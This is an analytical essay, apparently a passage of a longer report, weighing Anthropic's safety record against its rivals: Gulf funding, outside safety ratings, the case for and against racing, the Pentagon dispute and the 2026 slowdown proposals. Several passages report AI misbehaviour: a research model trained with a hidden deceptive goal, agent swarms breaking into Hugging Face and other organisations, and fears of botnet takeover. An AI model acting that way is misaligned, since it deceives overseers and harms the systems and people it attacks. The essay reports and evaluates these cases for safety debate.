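Anthropic may well hold its line at data centres. The reports on the funding rounds describe MGX and Qatar's fund as investors and do not mention data centres in return. The company has also refused a powerful customer, losing its business with the Pentagon in early 2026 after declining to lift its restrictions on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. But if it does hold the line, that will be because its leaders care about it, since their argument for taking the money would also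 justify building the data centres.

### The charge of hypocrisy

Amodei expected people to call the decision hypocritical, and they did. Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* described a "major reversal" by a company that had presented itself as a more ethical alternative to OpenAI, and accused him of giving in to the temptation of Gulf money. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* compared the message with his earlier statement about democracies. Kurko (2025) was more sympathetic in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, calling the problem troubling but potentially unavoidable.

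In the message, Amodei answered the charge in advance. He wrote that it was consistent to argue for a ban and then, if the ban fails and everyone else goes ahead, to reluctantly do the same. This is often true. A fisherman who campaigns for a catch limit is not a hypocrite if he keeps fishing while there is no limit, because the fish will disappear whether or not he stops.

But the argument that other companies were taking Gulf money does not fit Anthropic's own history very well, and it does not answer a concern about security. Anthropic had campaigned for a rule on data centres and chips, which by Amodei's account it was still following. Its known position on investment was its refusal of Saudi money, which was a decision for itself and not a proposal for the whole industry. If a Saudi stake endangered national security in 2024, it did so whether or not OpenAI took money from Abu Dhabi.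 If the danger was that an authoritarian state might gain leverage over an AI developer, the same concern applies to the UAE and Qatar. Amodei could instead have argued that those two were safer partners, or that the company's structure protected it from any investor.

Futurism's "major reversal" is also an exaggeration. Anthropic had not publicly refused Emirati or Qatari money, and the Abu Dhabi fund had owned shares for more than a year by the time Amodei wrote to staff. But the company did make a real change when it began to seek such money itself, because it now chose these investors, gave MGX a leading part in a round and spent the proceeds.

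Amodei was also answering a weak version of the criticism when he rejected the principle that no bad person should ever benefit. Few businesses could meet that standard, since anyone can end up owning publicly traded shares. A better objection is that he believed AI would be the most powerful technology in the world, and that its owners would share in enormous wealth. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that AI could "destabilize the geopolitical order", and Mint reported that the company valued the work AI might do at $40 trillion a year. On those assumptions, even a 1 or 2 per cent stake in Anthropic could make an undemocratic government considerably stronger. Amodei admitted this drawback, but in his message he weighed it only against Anthropic's need for capital.

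### Chip export controls

Anthropic's defenders can point to its continued support for export controls, which limit sales of advanced American chips to rival states. In the same message, Amodei repeated his opposition to selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China. In January 2026, weeks before MGX co-led the funding round, he told an interviewer in Davos that selling more advanced chips to China was a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

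Amodei's criticism of chip sales to China put him at odds with Nvidia, which wanted to make those sales and was both an investor in Anthropic and one of its suppliers. In November, Nvidia agreed to buy $10 billion more of Anthropic's stock. If Nvidia could not get Amodei to stop criticising the sales, a fund with a few per cent of Anthropic's shares probably would not change his mind about them either.

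Controls on China are a poor test of Gulf influence, though, because they barely affect Abu Dhabi and Qatar. Both would notice if Anthropic argued against sending chips to the Gulf. The UAE wants a very large number of American chips, and in May 2025 President Trump backed a plan for a giant data centre campus in Abu Dhabi, where OpenAI is to be a customer. Amodei told staff that Anthropic had argued strongly against large data centres in the region. If it argued less strongly after February 2026, it may have done so without its investors asking. Comparing what it told Congress and the Commerce Department about chips for the Gulf before and after MGX's investment would give better evidence than its statements about China.

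## How outside reviewers rated Anthropic against its rivals

Two non-profits have repeatedly rated Anthropic against its rivals. Anthropic came first in every round, though its marks were low. SaferAI, a French organisation that studies how AI companies manage risk, published its first ratings in October 2024. The Future of Life Institute, whose president, Max Tegmark, attacked Anthropic's lobbying on SB 1047, has published four editions of its AI Safety Index since December 2024.

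### Four editions of the AI Safety Index

For the fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven AI researchers and governance experts graded nine companies. The institute's staff gathered evidence in six domains on 37 points, such as whether a company lets outsiders test its models before release. They used company documents, news reports, benchmark results and the companies' answers to a 35-question survey.

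Reviewers graded the companies in the domains closest to their own expertise. They used an absolute standard and decided for themselves how much weight to give each point. The institute averaged their grades within each domain and then averaged the six domains, counting an A as 4 and an F as 0.

The table shows each company's overall grade, then its grade for existential safety, which covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. For December 2025, the table gives only an upper limit for existential safety, because The Independent reported that no company scored above a D.

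| Edition | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | C / D+ | D+ / D- | D+ / D |
| July 2025 | C+ / D | C / F | C- / D- |
| December 2025 | C+ / D at most | C+ / D at most | C / D at most |
| July 2026 | C+ / D+ | C / D+ | C / D |

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), the first edition, gave Anthropic 2.13 and OpenAI 1.32. By July 2026 Anthropic had 2.66 and OpenAI 2.28, so Anthropic's lead had shrunk by more than half. OpenAI's latest drop to a C means little, since its score was only 0.02 below the 2.3 that a C+ is worth.

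Going by the letter grades of July 2026, governance and information sharing account for about three-fifths of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, and existential safety accounts for none. Anthropic's grades in the first two domains had fallen since the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* of July 2025, from A- to B in governance and from A- to B+ in information sharing. The B in governance may already be too high, because the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, months before the stock listing weakened the trust.

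Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, is one of the institute's co-founders. The 2026 panel included two campaigners, David Krueger of Evitable and Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode. Campaigners may grade harshly, but they would probably do so for every company, which would affect the grades more than the ranking. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot check whether this happened.

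### Why SaferAI lowered Anthropic's score

SaferAI published its first ratings at the start of October 2024, while Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) was still in force. It assessed how companies searched their models for flaws, identified the ways a model could cause harm, and reduced the risk. TIME reported that Anthropic led with 2.2 out of 5, which SaferAI called "moderate". It rated OpenAI and Google DeepMind "weak" and Meta, Mistral and xAI "very weak".

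Anthropic replaced its policy two weeks later. SaferAI then cut the company's score to 1.9, which put it in the "weak" group with OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI objected that Anthropic had swapped precise thresholds and safeguards for general descriptions of what it hoped to detect and achieve.

Papadatos was right that the old rules, such as the one on autonomy tasks, were easier for outsiders to check. But a precise test can still be a bad one, as Anthropic had argued when it changed the rules. SaferAI gives higher scores to companies that commit themselves in advance, so a company's score will tend to fall when it gives itself more discretion, even if it has a good reason.

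In July 2025 SaferAI began giving its ratings as percentages. Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%, and no company rated better than "weak". Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, said Google scored low despite some good safety research because its policies contained few firm commitments. DeepMind replied that the ratings did not take all its safety work into account, according to Semafor.

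*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), SaferAI's most detailed comparison, scores the published safety policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria, many adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, the median was 18 per cent and Cohere came last with 8 per cent. Anthropic was the only company to describe a role resembling a chief risk officer, its Responsible Scaling Officer.

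No company reached 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most also scored near zero on committing to look for dangers they had not thought of. They described their protections against losing control of an AI mainly as research still to be done.

Other researchers have compared the policies without scoring them. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, proposed such policies in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* analysed the twelve that existed by the autumn of 2025. The forum post *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* found that the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar "bones", as all three companies name dangerous abilities to watch for and say what they will do when a model gets close to them. This is some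 evidence that rivals copied Anthropic's approach, at least in form.

### What the scores leave out

These rankings mostly measure what companies publish. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company's documented commitments may not match what it does, and that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A careless company with a long policy would therefore outscore a careful one with a short policy.

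The Future of Life Institute's index covers more than policies, but it has a similar problem. The institute cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are true. The index also leaves out some of the most important practices, such as spending on the security of model weights, because companies rarely disclose them. It can therefore do little to settle the dispute over whether Anthropic met its own security standard before it released Claude Opus 4, or the questions of what Dario Amodei told early investors and whether Gulf funds have any informal influence over the company.

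Companies can also affect their grades by cooperating. In 2026, one of the ten points reviewers considered on information sharing was whether a company had answered the institute's survey. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not answer it for the previous edition, according to Axios' *AI firms flunk existential risk planning, new report finds* (2025). Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Meta answered in 2026 and rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI did not answer and fell from fourth to seventh. Meta also rose because it had published a fuller safety policy, and xAI also fell because reviewers criticised it over reports that people used its Grok model to make sexual images of children.

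Mistral, which came last, told AFP that the index did not suit its approach to developing AI, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases models that anyone can download and modify, while most of the companies ranked above it keep theirs closed. This difference does not fully explain its ranking, because Mistral also did badly on safety benchmarks.

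The two non-profits' results are also less independent than they look. The institute has its own panel grade safety frameworks, but it uses SaferAI's list of indicators and draws on SaferAI's evidence. When both put Anthropic first on this subject, they are relying partly on the same documents.

### What OpenAI and Google did in the spring of 2025

Two decisions by Anthropic's main rivals help show how much its first place means. On 15 April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the counterpart of Anthropic's RSP, to say that it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce any adjustment publicly, keep its safeguards at a more protective level, and not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

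Anthropic had adopted a similar footnote six months earlier, so the clause does little to distinguish the two companies. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a paper by the research organisation GovAI, found that Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon also consider how much risk their models add to the risk from competitors' models.

Stelling and colleagues warn that such comparisons could let companies weaken their standards together. Suppose one company releases a poorly protected model that can help make a biological weapon. A second company relaxes its own filters because its model now adds little to the danger, and a third does the same after comparing itself with the first two. Both later companies can truthfully claim to have added little danger, but the public now faces three poorly protected models.

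Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, in late March 2025 without a model card, which would have described its safety tests. Google said the release was experimental, although the public could already use the model. It published a short card about three weeks later and added more detail afterward.

A year earlier in Seoul, Google had joined other developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, in promising to be open about how they manage severe risks. In August about sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking that promise. The accusation is debatable, because the Seoul commitments set no deadline for publishing test results, but for three weeks outsiders could not see what Google had tested. By contrast, Anthropic published the equivalent documents for Claude 3 and Claude Opus 4 on the day it released each model.

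### Best of the group and good enough

Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from D+ in December 2024 to B- in July 2026, even though the company dropped its commitment to pause in between. The reviewers credited it with the most detailed framework in the industry, including outside reviews of its Risk Reports. But one reviewer wrote that dropping the commitment had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the institute's first recommendation to Anthropic was to restore it. The grade seems to reflect how thoroughly Anthropic describes its framework more than how strictly the framework binds the company.

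Anthropic also had the best grade for current harms, a B-, although reviewers criticised its "questionable military engagements", meaning its work for the Pentagon and a reported link between Claude and an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which reportedly killed around 120 children. Amodei said in June that he did not know how the military had used the system. He maintained that the use did not violate Anthropic's rules because a human had made the final decision. The reviewers may have been harder on Anthropic here than on its rivals, since they explicitly weighed military work only in its case, although OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also dropped their bans on such work.

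The harshest comments concern existential safety. The panel found that none of the three leaders had an explicit strategy, and that they scored above the other companies only because they had done more research and supported more outside researchers. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". Several said Anthropic and OpenAI were racing towards self-improving AI and risking permanent loss of control. After the previous edition, Tegmark had told Fortune (2025) that reviewers found it "kind of jarring" for companies to pursue superintelligence without a plan to manage it safely. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which is consistent with the panel's finding.

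Stelling and colleagues allow that low scores may be natural for such a young industry. But they also calculated that a company would score 51 per cent if it adopted, on each criterion, the best practice that any of the twelve companies had already written down. Anthropic scored 34 per cent, so it could have improved a good deal by copying its competitors, without waiting for new science.

One reviewer in 2026 accused the industry of "safety-washing", or presenting a product as safer than the alternatives when the differences on the largest risks are marginal. The grades support this for existential safety, where Anthropic and OpenAI both have a D+. But the grades still give customers and job applicants choosing between the two some reason to prefer Anthropic, mainly for its governance and openness.

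## Does competing at the frontier undermine the founding premise?

Outside reviewers have ranked Anthropic first for safety since 2024, usually by a small margin. The rankings help anyone choosing between Anthropic and OpenAI, but they don't show that the public is safer because both companies exist. Anthropic argued in *Core views* that careful researchers need frontier models to study. By the autumn of 2026 it was competing with OpenAI to sell the best ones, and some of its oldest allies thought it was helping to create the danger it had set out to reduce.

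### The case for competing

Anthropic's defence starts from the belief that powerful AI will arrive whether or not Anthropic helps to build it. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, argued that nobody can suppress the recipe, because it needs little more than data and computing power. If companies in democracies agreed to slow down, he wrote, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he saw no way to make them stop. In June 2026 Anthropic made a similar argument about careless developers in general. It said that slowing the process by which AI builds better AI would be good, but that everyone could be less safe if a slowdown "lets the least cautious actors catch up technologically", according to Olson, in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*

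People can accept this argument without liking the race. Before he joined Anthropic, Holden Karnofsky compared the problem to racing through a minefield against reckless opponents. A careful runner wants to get across first but may step on a mine by hurrying, and any explosion hurts everyone. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined the company in 2025 to help shape Claude's character, although he thought the technology had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future. If the race will go on without them, people like Carlsmith can reasonably want at least one of the leaders to take the danger seriously.

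Anthropic's supporters can also point to research that would be hard to do elsewhere. In 2023 Evan Hubinger's team was building a version of Claude with a secret goal, to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*. The researchers wanted to know whether standard training would remove the deception, which required retraining the model in ways that few companies would allow a customer to. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and claimed that weak models teach researchers very little about strong ones. He compared alignment research on 2023 models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought current models offered far more insight because they can act on their own and deceive people.

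The race to the top, Anthropic's hope that competitors will copy its safety practices, extends the argument to models that Anthropic does not build. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done this, he wrote, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He said that customers and the press sometimes have the same effect, and that all of this works better for a company in the lead.

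A leading company may also have more influence over policy. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that when Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expressed support. Altman also promised to match one of Anthropic's commitments. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which did not sell AI models, called for a pause in an open letter, but none of the leading companies paused.

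### The case against competing

Critics dispute that rivals would have built the technology anyway. One of them, drawing on the journalist Karen Hao's book about OpenAI, traced the race to the years when Anthropic's founders worked there. Hao reported that Amodei wanted OpenAI to scale its language model as fast as possible but not release it immediately. For GPT-3 he insisted on using all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, at a time when researchers considered a few dozen chips a lot. Some colleagues wanted to scale more gradually. Google and China's technology companies did not fully commit to rapid scaling until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

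If Hao is right, Amodei's circle argued that others would soon build large language models when hardly anyone else was trying to. The critic guessed that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. He admitted that his analysis was not balanced. People outside Amodei's circle, including Altman, also pushed OpenAI to scale. Still, this history is a good reason to distrust the founders when they call a development inevitable. It has less bearing on what Anthropic should do now, because by 2026 several companies were spending enormous sums on the same technology and would not stop if Anthropic did.

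AI companies have since come to cite the race itself as a reason to keep racing. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said his company was pursuing recursive self-improvement because it believed it could not stay at the frontier otherwise, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*. Jacob Coxon said much the same about Anthropic when he resigned. Olson called the reasoning circular and unfalsifiable. Each company may be right that its own restraint would change little, but together they create the speed they all say they fear.

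Critics also argue that a careful company in a race will gradually become less careful. Their best evidence is Anthropic's explanation for dropping its unconditional commitment to pause in version 3.0 of the RSP. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, Jared Kaplan told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The blogger noted that investors valued Anthropic at about $4 billion when it made the commitment and $380 billion when it withdrew it, but did not claim a causal link. Kaplan's remark is much better evidence than the valuations because he named competition as the reason.

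The last charge is that Anthropic's reputation for safety draws talented people and money into the race. Amodei's story about recruits supports this charge as well as it supports his own argument. If people join because they admire Anthropic's safety practices, some of them will end up making models more capable, as Coxon did. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, as saying that by building AI, Anthropic "makes it okay for anybody to build AI". Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and was debating Shapira, thought Anthropic was well placed to handle the safety problem, but he too said it would be better if nobody were moving towards superintelligence.

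Financial ties may also discourage criticism of Anthropic. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* describes the company's leaders as roughly the sole funders of the AI safety field, and people in the field as hesitant to criticise Anthropic for that reason. "Sole" is an exaggeration, since Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz have also funded the field for years, but both have invested in Anthropic. The concern will grow as the founders begin to give away their shares.

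Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, saw the founding premise as too narrow from the start. She said that Anthropic had always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to the harm that chatbots already cause, and that it was now dropping a "veneer of safety".

A former OpenAI researcher objected that the long critique of November 2025 seemed designed to lower trust in Anthropic rather than to work out what was true. He wanted its author to compare Anthropic's conduct with a clear standard, such as other laboratories or ordinary companies, and to separate what he knew from what he had inferred. He also thought critics should consider that Anthropic's leaders might simply have changed their minds. The author replied that a blunt conclusion can still be accurate, and asked for specific examples of unfairness.

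Both had a point. Anthropic's broken understandings and revised rules are worth recording even if the person who collected them is hostile, but "untrustworthy" means little without a comparison. The objector disclosed that two-thirds of his wealth was in OpenAI shares, so he had no obvious reason to defend Anthropic. Comparing Anthropic with its rivals is a fair test of a company that asks people to prefer it to them, but it works less well for a company that might cause a catastrophe, because being better than OpenAI may not be enough.

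In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. If they are right, it would make no difference if a careful company built it first.

### An illustration with invented numbers

The numbers here are made up to show how the argument works, and they are not estimates of the real risks.

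Suppose a careful company can either stay out of the race or compete. If it stays out, a less careful rival leads and the chance of a catastrophe is *r*. If it competes, it has a chance *q* of leading instead, and the risk in that case is only *s*. Competing also speeds everyone up, which adds *a* to the risk whoever leads. The total risk from competing is therefore *qs* + (1 − *q*)*r* + *a*. This is lower than *r* only if

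*q*(*r* − *s*) > *a*

Suppose the risk is 20 per cent if Anthropic stays out of frontier development. If it competes, it has a one-in-ten chance of cutting that risk to 10 per cent, so the average risk falls to 19 per cent before counting any risk added by speeding up AI development. Competing then makes the world safer only if the added risk is less than one percentage point.

The limit changes a great deal with the assumptions:

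| Assumption | *q* | *r* | *s* | Most that speed can add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1 point |
| Competing makes the careful company much more likely to lead | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 5 points |
| The careful company cuts corners to keep up | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 | Half a point |
| Nobody can build the technology safely | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | Nothing |

Amodei would say that the formula leaves out the race to the top. Suppose that competing also lowers the rival's risk by *t*. Competing is then worthwhile if *q*(*r* − *s*) + (1 − *q*)*t* > *a*. If *t* is only two points, the limit on *a* in the starting case rises from 1 point to 2.8, with 1.8 points coming from the rival's improvement and only 1 from the company's chance of leading. A careful company that probably won't win therefore has to care more about whether its rivals copy its safety practices than about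 beating them.

### Which parts have evidence

Anthropic can clearly lead. Amodei wrote that it had its Mythos-class models, which are strong at hacking, several months before anyone else had an equivalent. But *q* is the added chance that a careful company leads when it matters most, and nobody knows when that will be. Some of Anthropic's staff might also have stayed at OpenAI and made it more careful if Anthropic had never existed.

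The evidence on *r* − *s* favours Anthropic but does not establish the size of the difference. Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, found much more understanding and responsibility among Anthropic's technical staff than at other companies. David Robinson, the lead writer of OpenAI's safety reports, had just resigned in protest at the company's culture. Mowshowitz still thought people at Anthropic badly underestimated the problem, and saw a growing belief there that the company would muddle through because it was better run than its rivals.

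Outside reviewers found the least difference between developers on the dangers that matter most for this calculation. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's panel gave Anthropic and OpenAI the same D+ for existential safety. Both companies' models had broken into outside organisations during tests, though Amodei described Anthropic's incidents as less severe. If the main risk comes from the difficulty of the problem rather than from careless developers, *r* and *s* may be close.

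There is better evidence that rivals copied Anthropic. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after the first RSP, and Google DeepMind published a similar policy the following May. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI followed in early 2025. By that autumn twelve companies had such policies.

Anthropic cannot take all the credit for this, since METR had proposed such policies first and many developers promised governments at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish theirs. And a published policy does not show that a company has become safer. Competitors can also copy loopholes, as OpenAI may have done with its clause about less careful rivals.

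The clearest recent case of a rival following Anthropic on safety is OpenAI quickly matching its offer to let independent evaluators work inside the company. But Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reported that neither company had given evaluators the full employee-like access it promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also objected that a company in the lead pulls its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as a race towards better safety. He thought the safety gains didn't justify this because he considered even the best current practice woefully inadequate.

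Nobody has measured *a*, although the critics' case depends on it. Amodei conceded that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The Center for AI Safety claimed that Anthropic, by concentrating on coding, had advanced recursive self-improvement more aggressively than any other company, but it offered no way to compare the companies. OpenAI was also openly trying to advance recursive self-improvement.

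In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models became critically dangerous could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time for alignment, which suggests that *a* could be large. If each extra year of preparation were worth two points in the illustration, a company that brought the danger forward by six months would cancel the whole benefit of competing in the starting case.

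The founding premise is easier to defend than the case for leading. Hubinger's 2023 experiment used a model that was good but not the best available, and Anthropic could have run it without selling Claude. Access to models near the frontier is enough for most such research, as Amodei said in 2022. Anthropic's case for competing for first place has to rest on its influence over rivals and governments, which it has demonstrated only in part. Amodei also noted that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading.

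### The Pentagon dispute

In February 2026 the Defense Department demanded that Anthropic remove restrictions on how the military could use Claude. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The government stopped doing business with the company and labelled it a risk to the military's supply chain, which also threatened its dealings with defence contractors. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours. In November Anthropic was still fighting the government in court, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026).

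The dispute is the best evidence that Anthropic will accept a large loss to keep a rule, since a company that cared only about winning would probably have signed. Amodei later said the company's public stance could have seriously damaged its future, and he could not have known in February that investors would value it at nearly $1 trillion by May.

Anthropic's refusal is weaker evidence for the race to the top. A competitor was ready to take the work, so the refusal may have changed who supplied the Pentagon more than what the Pentagon could do. The restrictions also concerned how a customer might misuse a finished model. Anthropic kept them without slowing its research, whereas keeping the pause commitment it withdrew that same month might have forced it to slow down.

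### The call to slow down

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026, within a week of Coxon's resignation. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed: AI had been improving much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

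His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check its practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, while allowing for the difficulty of checking that everyone complies.

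Anthropic committed only to the first step, which lets outsiders see how fast the company is moving but does not slow it down. This is consistent with version 3.0 of the RSP, where Anthropic had said it could not follow industry-wide recommendations alone.

Amodei also defended his earlier opposition to a pause, writing that it had made little sense in 2023 because developers could not have done much useful alignment research with the extra time. That is a fair point about research, but governments could have used the time to write laws and train inspectors. Amodei himself argued in the same essay that society needs more time to deliberate. In September 2026 the United States still had no federal law on frontier safety.

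The response showed how far a leading company's influence extends. Other chief executives agreed with Amodei, but President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance, Alberto reported. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, said the proposal did not go nearly far enough and called for a ban on self-improving AI and criminal penalties for developers, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). Amodei had made a slowdown respectable to discuss within the industry, but he had not persuaded the American and Chinese governments, whose agreement he needed most.

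### Nathan Calvin and Amodei on which acts count

In October Nathan Calvin, the lawyer who had criticised Anthropic's draft federal bill, asked what kind of company Anthropic really was and listed nine things it had done that were hard to reconcile with its image. Amodei replied at length, listing costly decisions that Anthropic had made for safety. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz reproduced the reply and praised Amodei for engaging with the substance of Calvin's criticism.

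The two lists concern different parts of the calculation. The table matches the main new items to the terms in the illustration.

| What Anthropic did | Cited by | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered biology questions so strictly that it blocks legitimate researchers, while rivals advertise looser rules | Amodei | Lowers *s* |
| Kept Mythos-class models from general release from February to June 2026, and gave selected partners access for cyberdefence | Amodei | Lowers *s*, and gave up part of its lead |
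| Refused to sell to companies under Chinese control, even through other countries | Amodei | Costs sales, and may slow Chinese rivals |
| Set up a team to design its own chips and made deals for $500 billion of computing power | Calvin | Raises *q* and *a* |
| Let Claude lead 26 per cent of its AI development tasks and spent heavily on automating research | Calvin | Raises *q* and *a* |
| Wrote a separate compliance framework for the law, with no binding rules on internal use of models | Calvin | May raise *s* |

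Amodei's best example is probably the delayed general release of Mythos. By his account, many companies used the delay to fix their security before such tools became widely available, and Anthropic gave up much of a several-month lead. Mowshowitz agreed that the items on Amodei's list were costly but thought that other considerations had forced several of them. Anthropic could still use the models itself, so the delay may have done little to slow the company's research.

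Amodei dismissed the chips, the computing deals and the spending on automated research as ordinary business that came before his call to slow down. This is his weakest answer, because these activities are ordinary for a company in a race, and Calvin was asking whether a safety company should be in the race. The deals will also support larger models for years after the call.

Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled three other items better: the draft bill, a letter to Congress, and a comment made after the White House announced a voluntary safety accord. In the letter, which the company later walked back, Anthropic had attributed its models' break-ins to badly configured tests "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". The comment was that "you can't do safety from second place". If Anthropic believed that, every safety measure that lost it the lead, including the Mythos delay,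 would be self-defeating. The comment is also much stronger than Amodei's later view that the race to the top merely works better from the front.

Mowshowitz thought people's opinion of Anthropic depends on how hard they believe the problem is. Those who think good management and real concern for safety can solve it will think Anthropic mostly does well. Those who think it needs something beyond Anthropic's methods will find little comfort in anything on Amodei's list. A longer list of sacrifices cannot resolve this disagreement, which is about *s*.

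### The flotation and the MisAnthropic Statement

Anthropic's prospectus described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* Claude reportedly accounted for more than 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. That same month, Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement must be pursued very carefully, "if at all". Anthropic was therefore promoting its shares partly on the basis of a process that its chief executive thought might escape human control.

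Anthropic was candid about the danger in its prospectus. It devoted 80 of the 261 pages to risk factors, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and wrote that the market would reward reliable and secure systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors*. But companies have to disclose serious risks to investors anyway, and disclosing them does not slow development. So far, the market has mainly rewarded Anthropic for capable models. If customers mostly pay for capability, the listing adds shareholders who want the company to go faster.

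On 18 November, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety published the MisAnthropic Statement. The signatories wrote that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first". They accused the company of undercutting its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation, and concluded that it "is not a safe AI company". At least 80 prominent people had signed when The National reported on the statement, and the number of signatories later passed 1,000.

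The signatories were an unusual mixture. The economist Oliver Hart and the physicist Sheldon Glashow, both Nobel laureates, signed alongside the computer scientist Judea Pearl. So did Guillaume Verdon, a leading voice of the movement that wants AI to develop faster, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Anthropic's rival xAI, according to Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026). Anthropic's defenders can fairly discount Verdon's and Babuschkin's signatures because of these interests. Most of the other signatories have no such interest, but few of them have expert knowledge of how Anthropic tests its models, so their signatures are mainly evidence of how widespread the distrust is.

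The charge about self-improvement is well supported, because Anthropic's public warnings and its pitch to investors are both on record. The charge about pledges is also well supported, at least for the pause. The complaint about lobbying is only half right, because Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and opposed a federal ban on state AI laws. The signatories did not claim that any rival was safer, so their conclusion is compatible with Coxon's view that Anthropic is the most responsible of the leading companies. To establish that the company is a net danger, they would need to show that it has done more harm by speeding up the race than good by improving it, and their statement does not estimate either effect.

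### Six weeks

Eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no particular incident had prompted the decision and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic had already transferred dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and planned to add more than a hundred, including people who led work on capabilities. It also said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. Amodei described these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

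This is the first step in the dispute that directly lowers *a*, and Anthropic took it without waiting for its rivals. That is hard to reconcile with the company's February argument that pausing alone would achieve little. A short delay may be cheap enough to be worth making as an example, especially for a company that has just raised $81 billion. The delay also gives Anthropic's security staff time to work on a model before it exists, which the company's old policy was designed to ensure.

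Still, six weeks is short compared with the extra year or two that Amodei thought could greatly reduce the risk. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely, but he did not say what would convince him. Extending the delay while a competitor was releasing a better model would be much stronger evidence that Anthropic can compete at the frontier and still choose to slow down.
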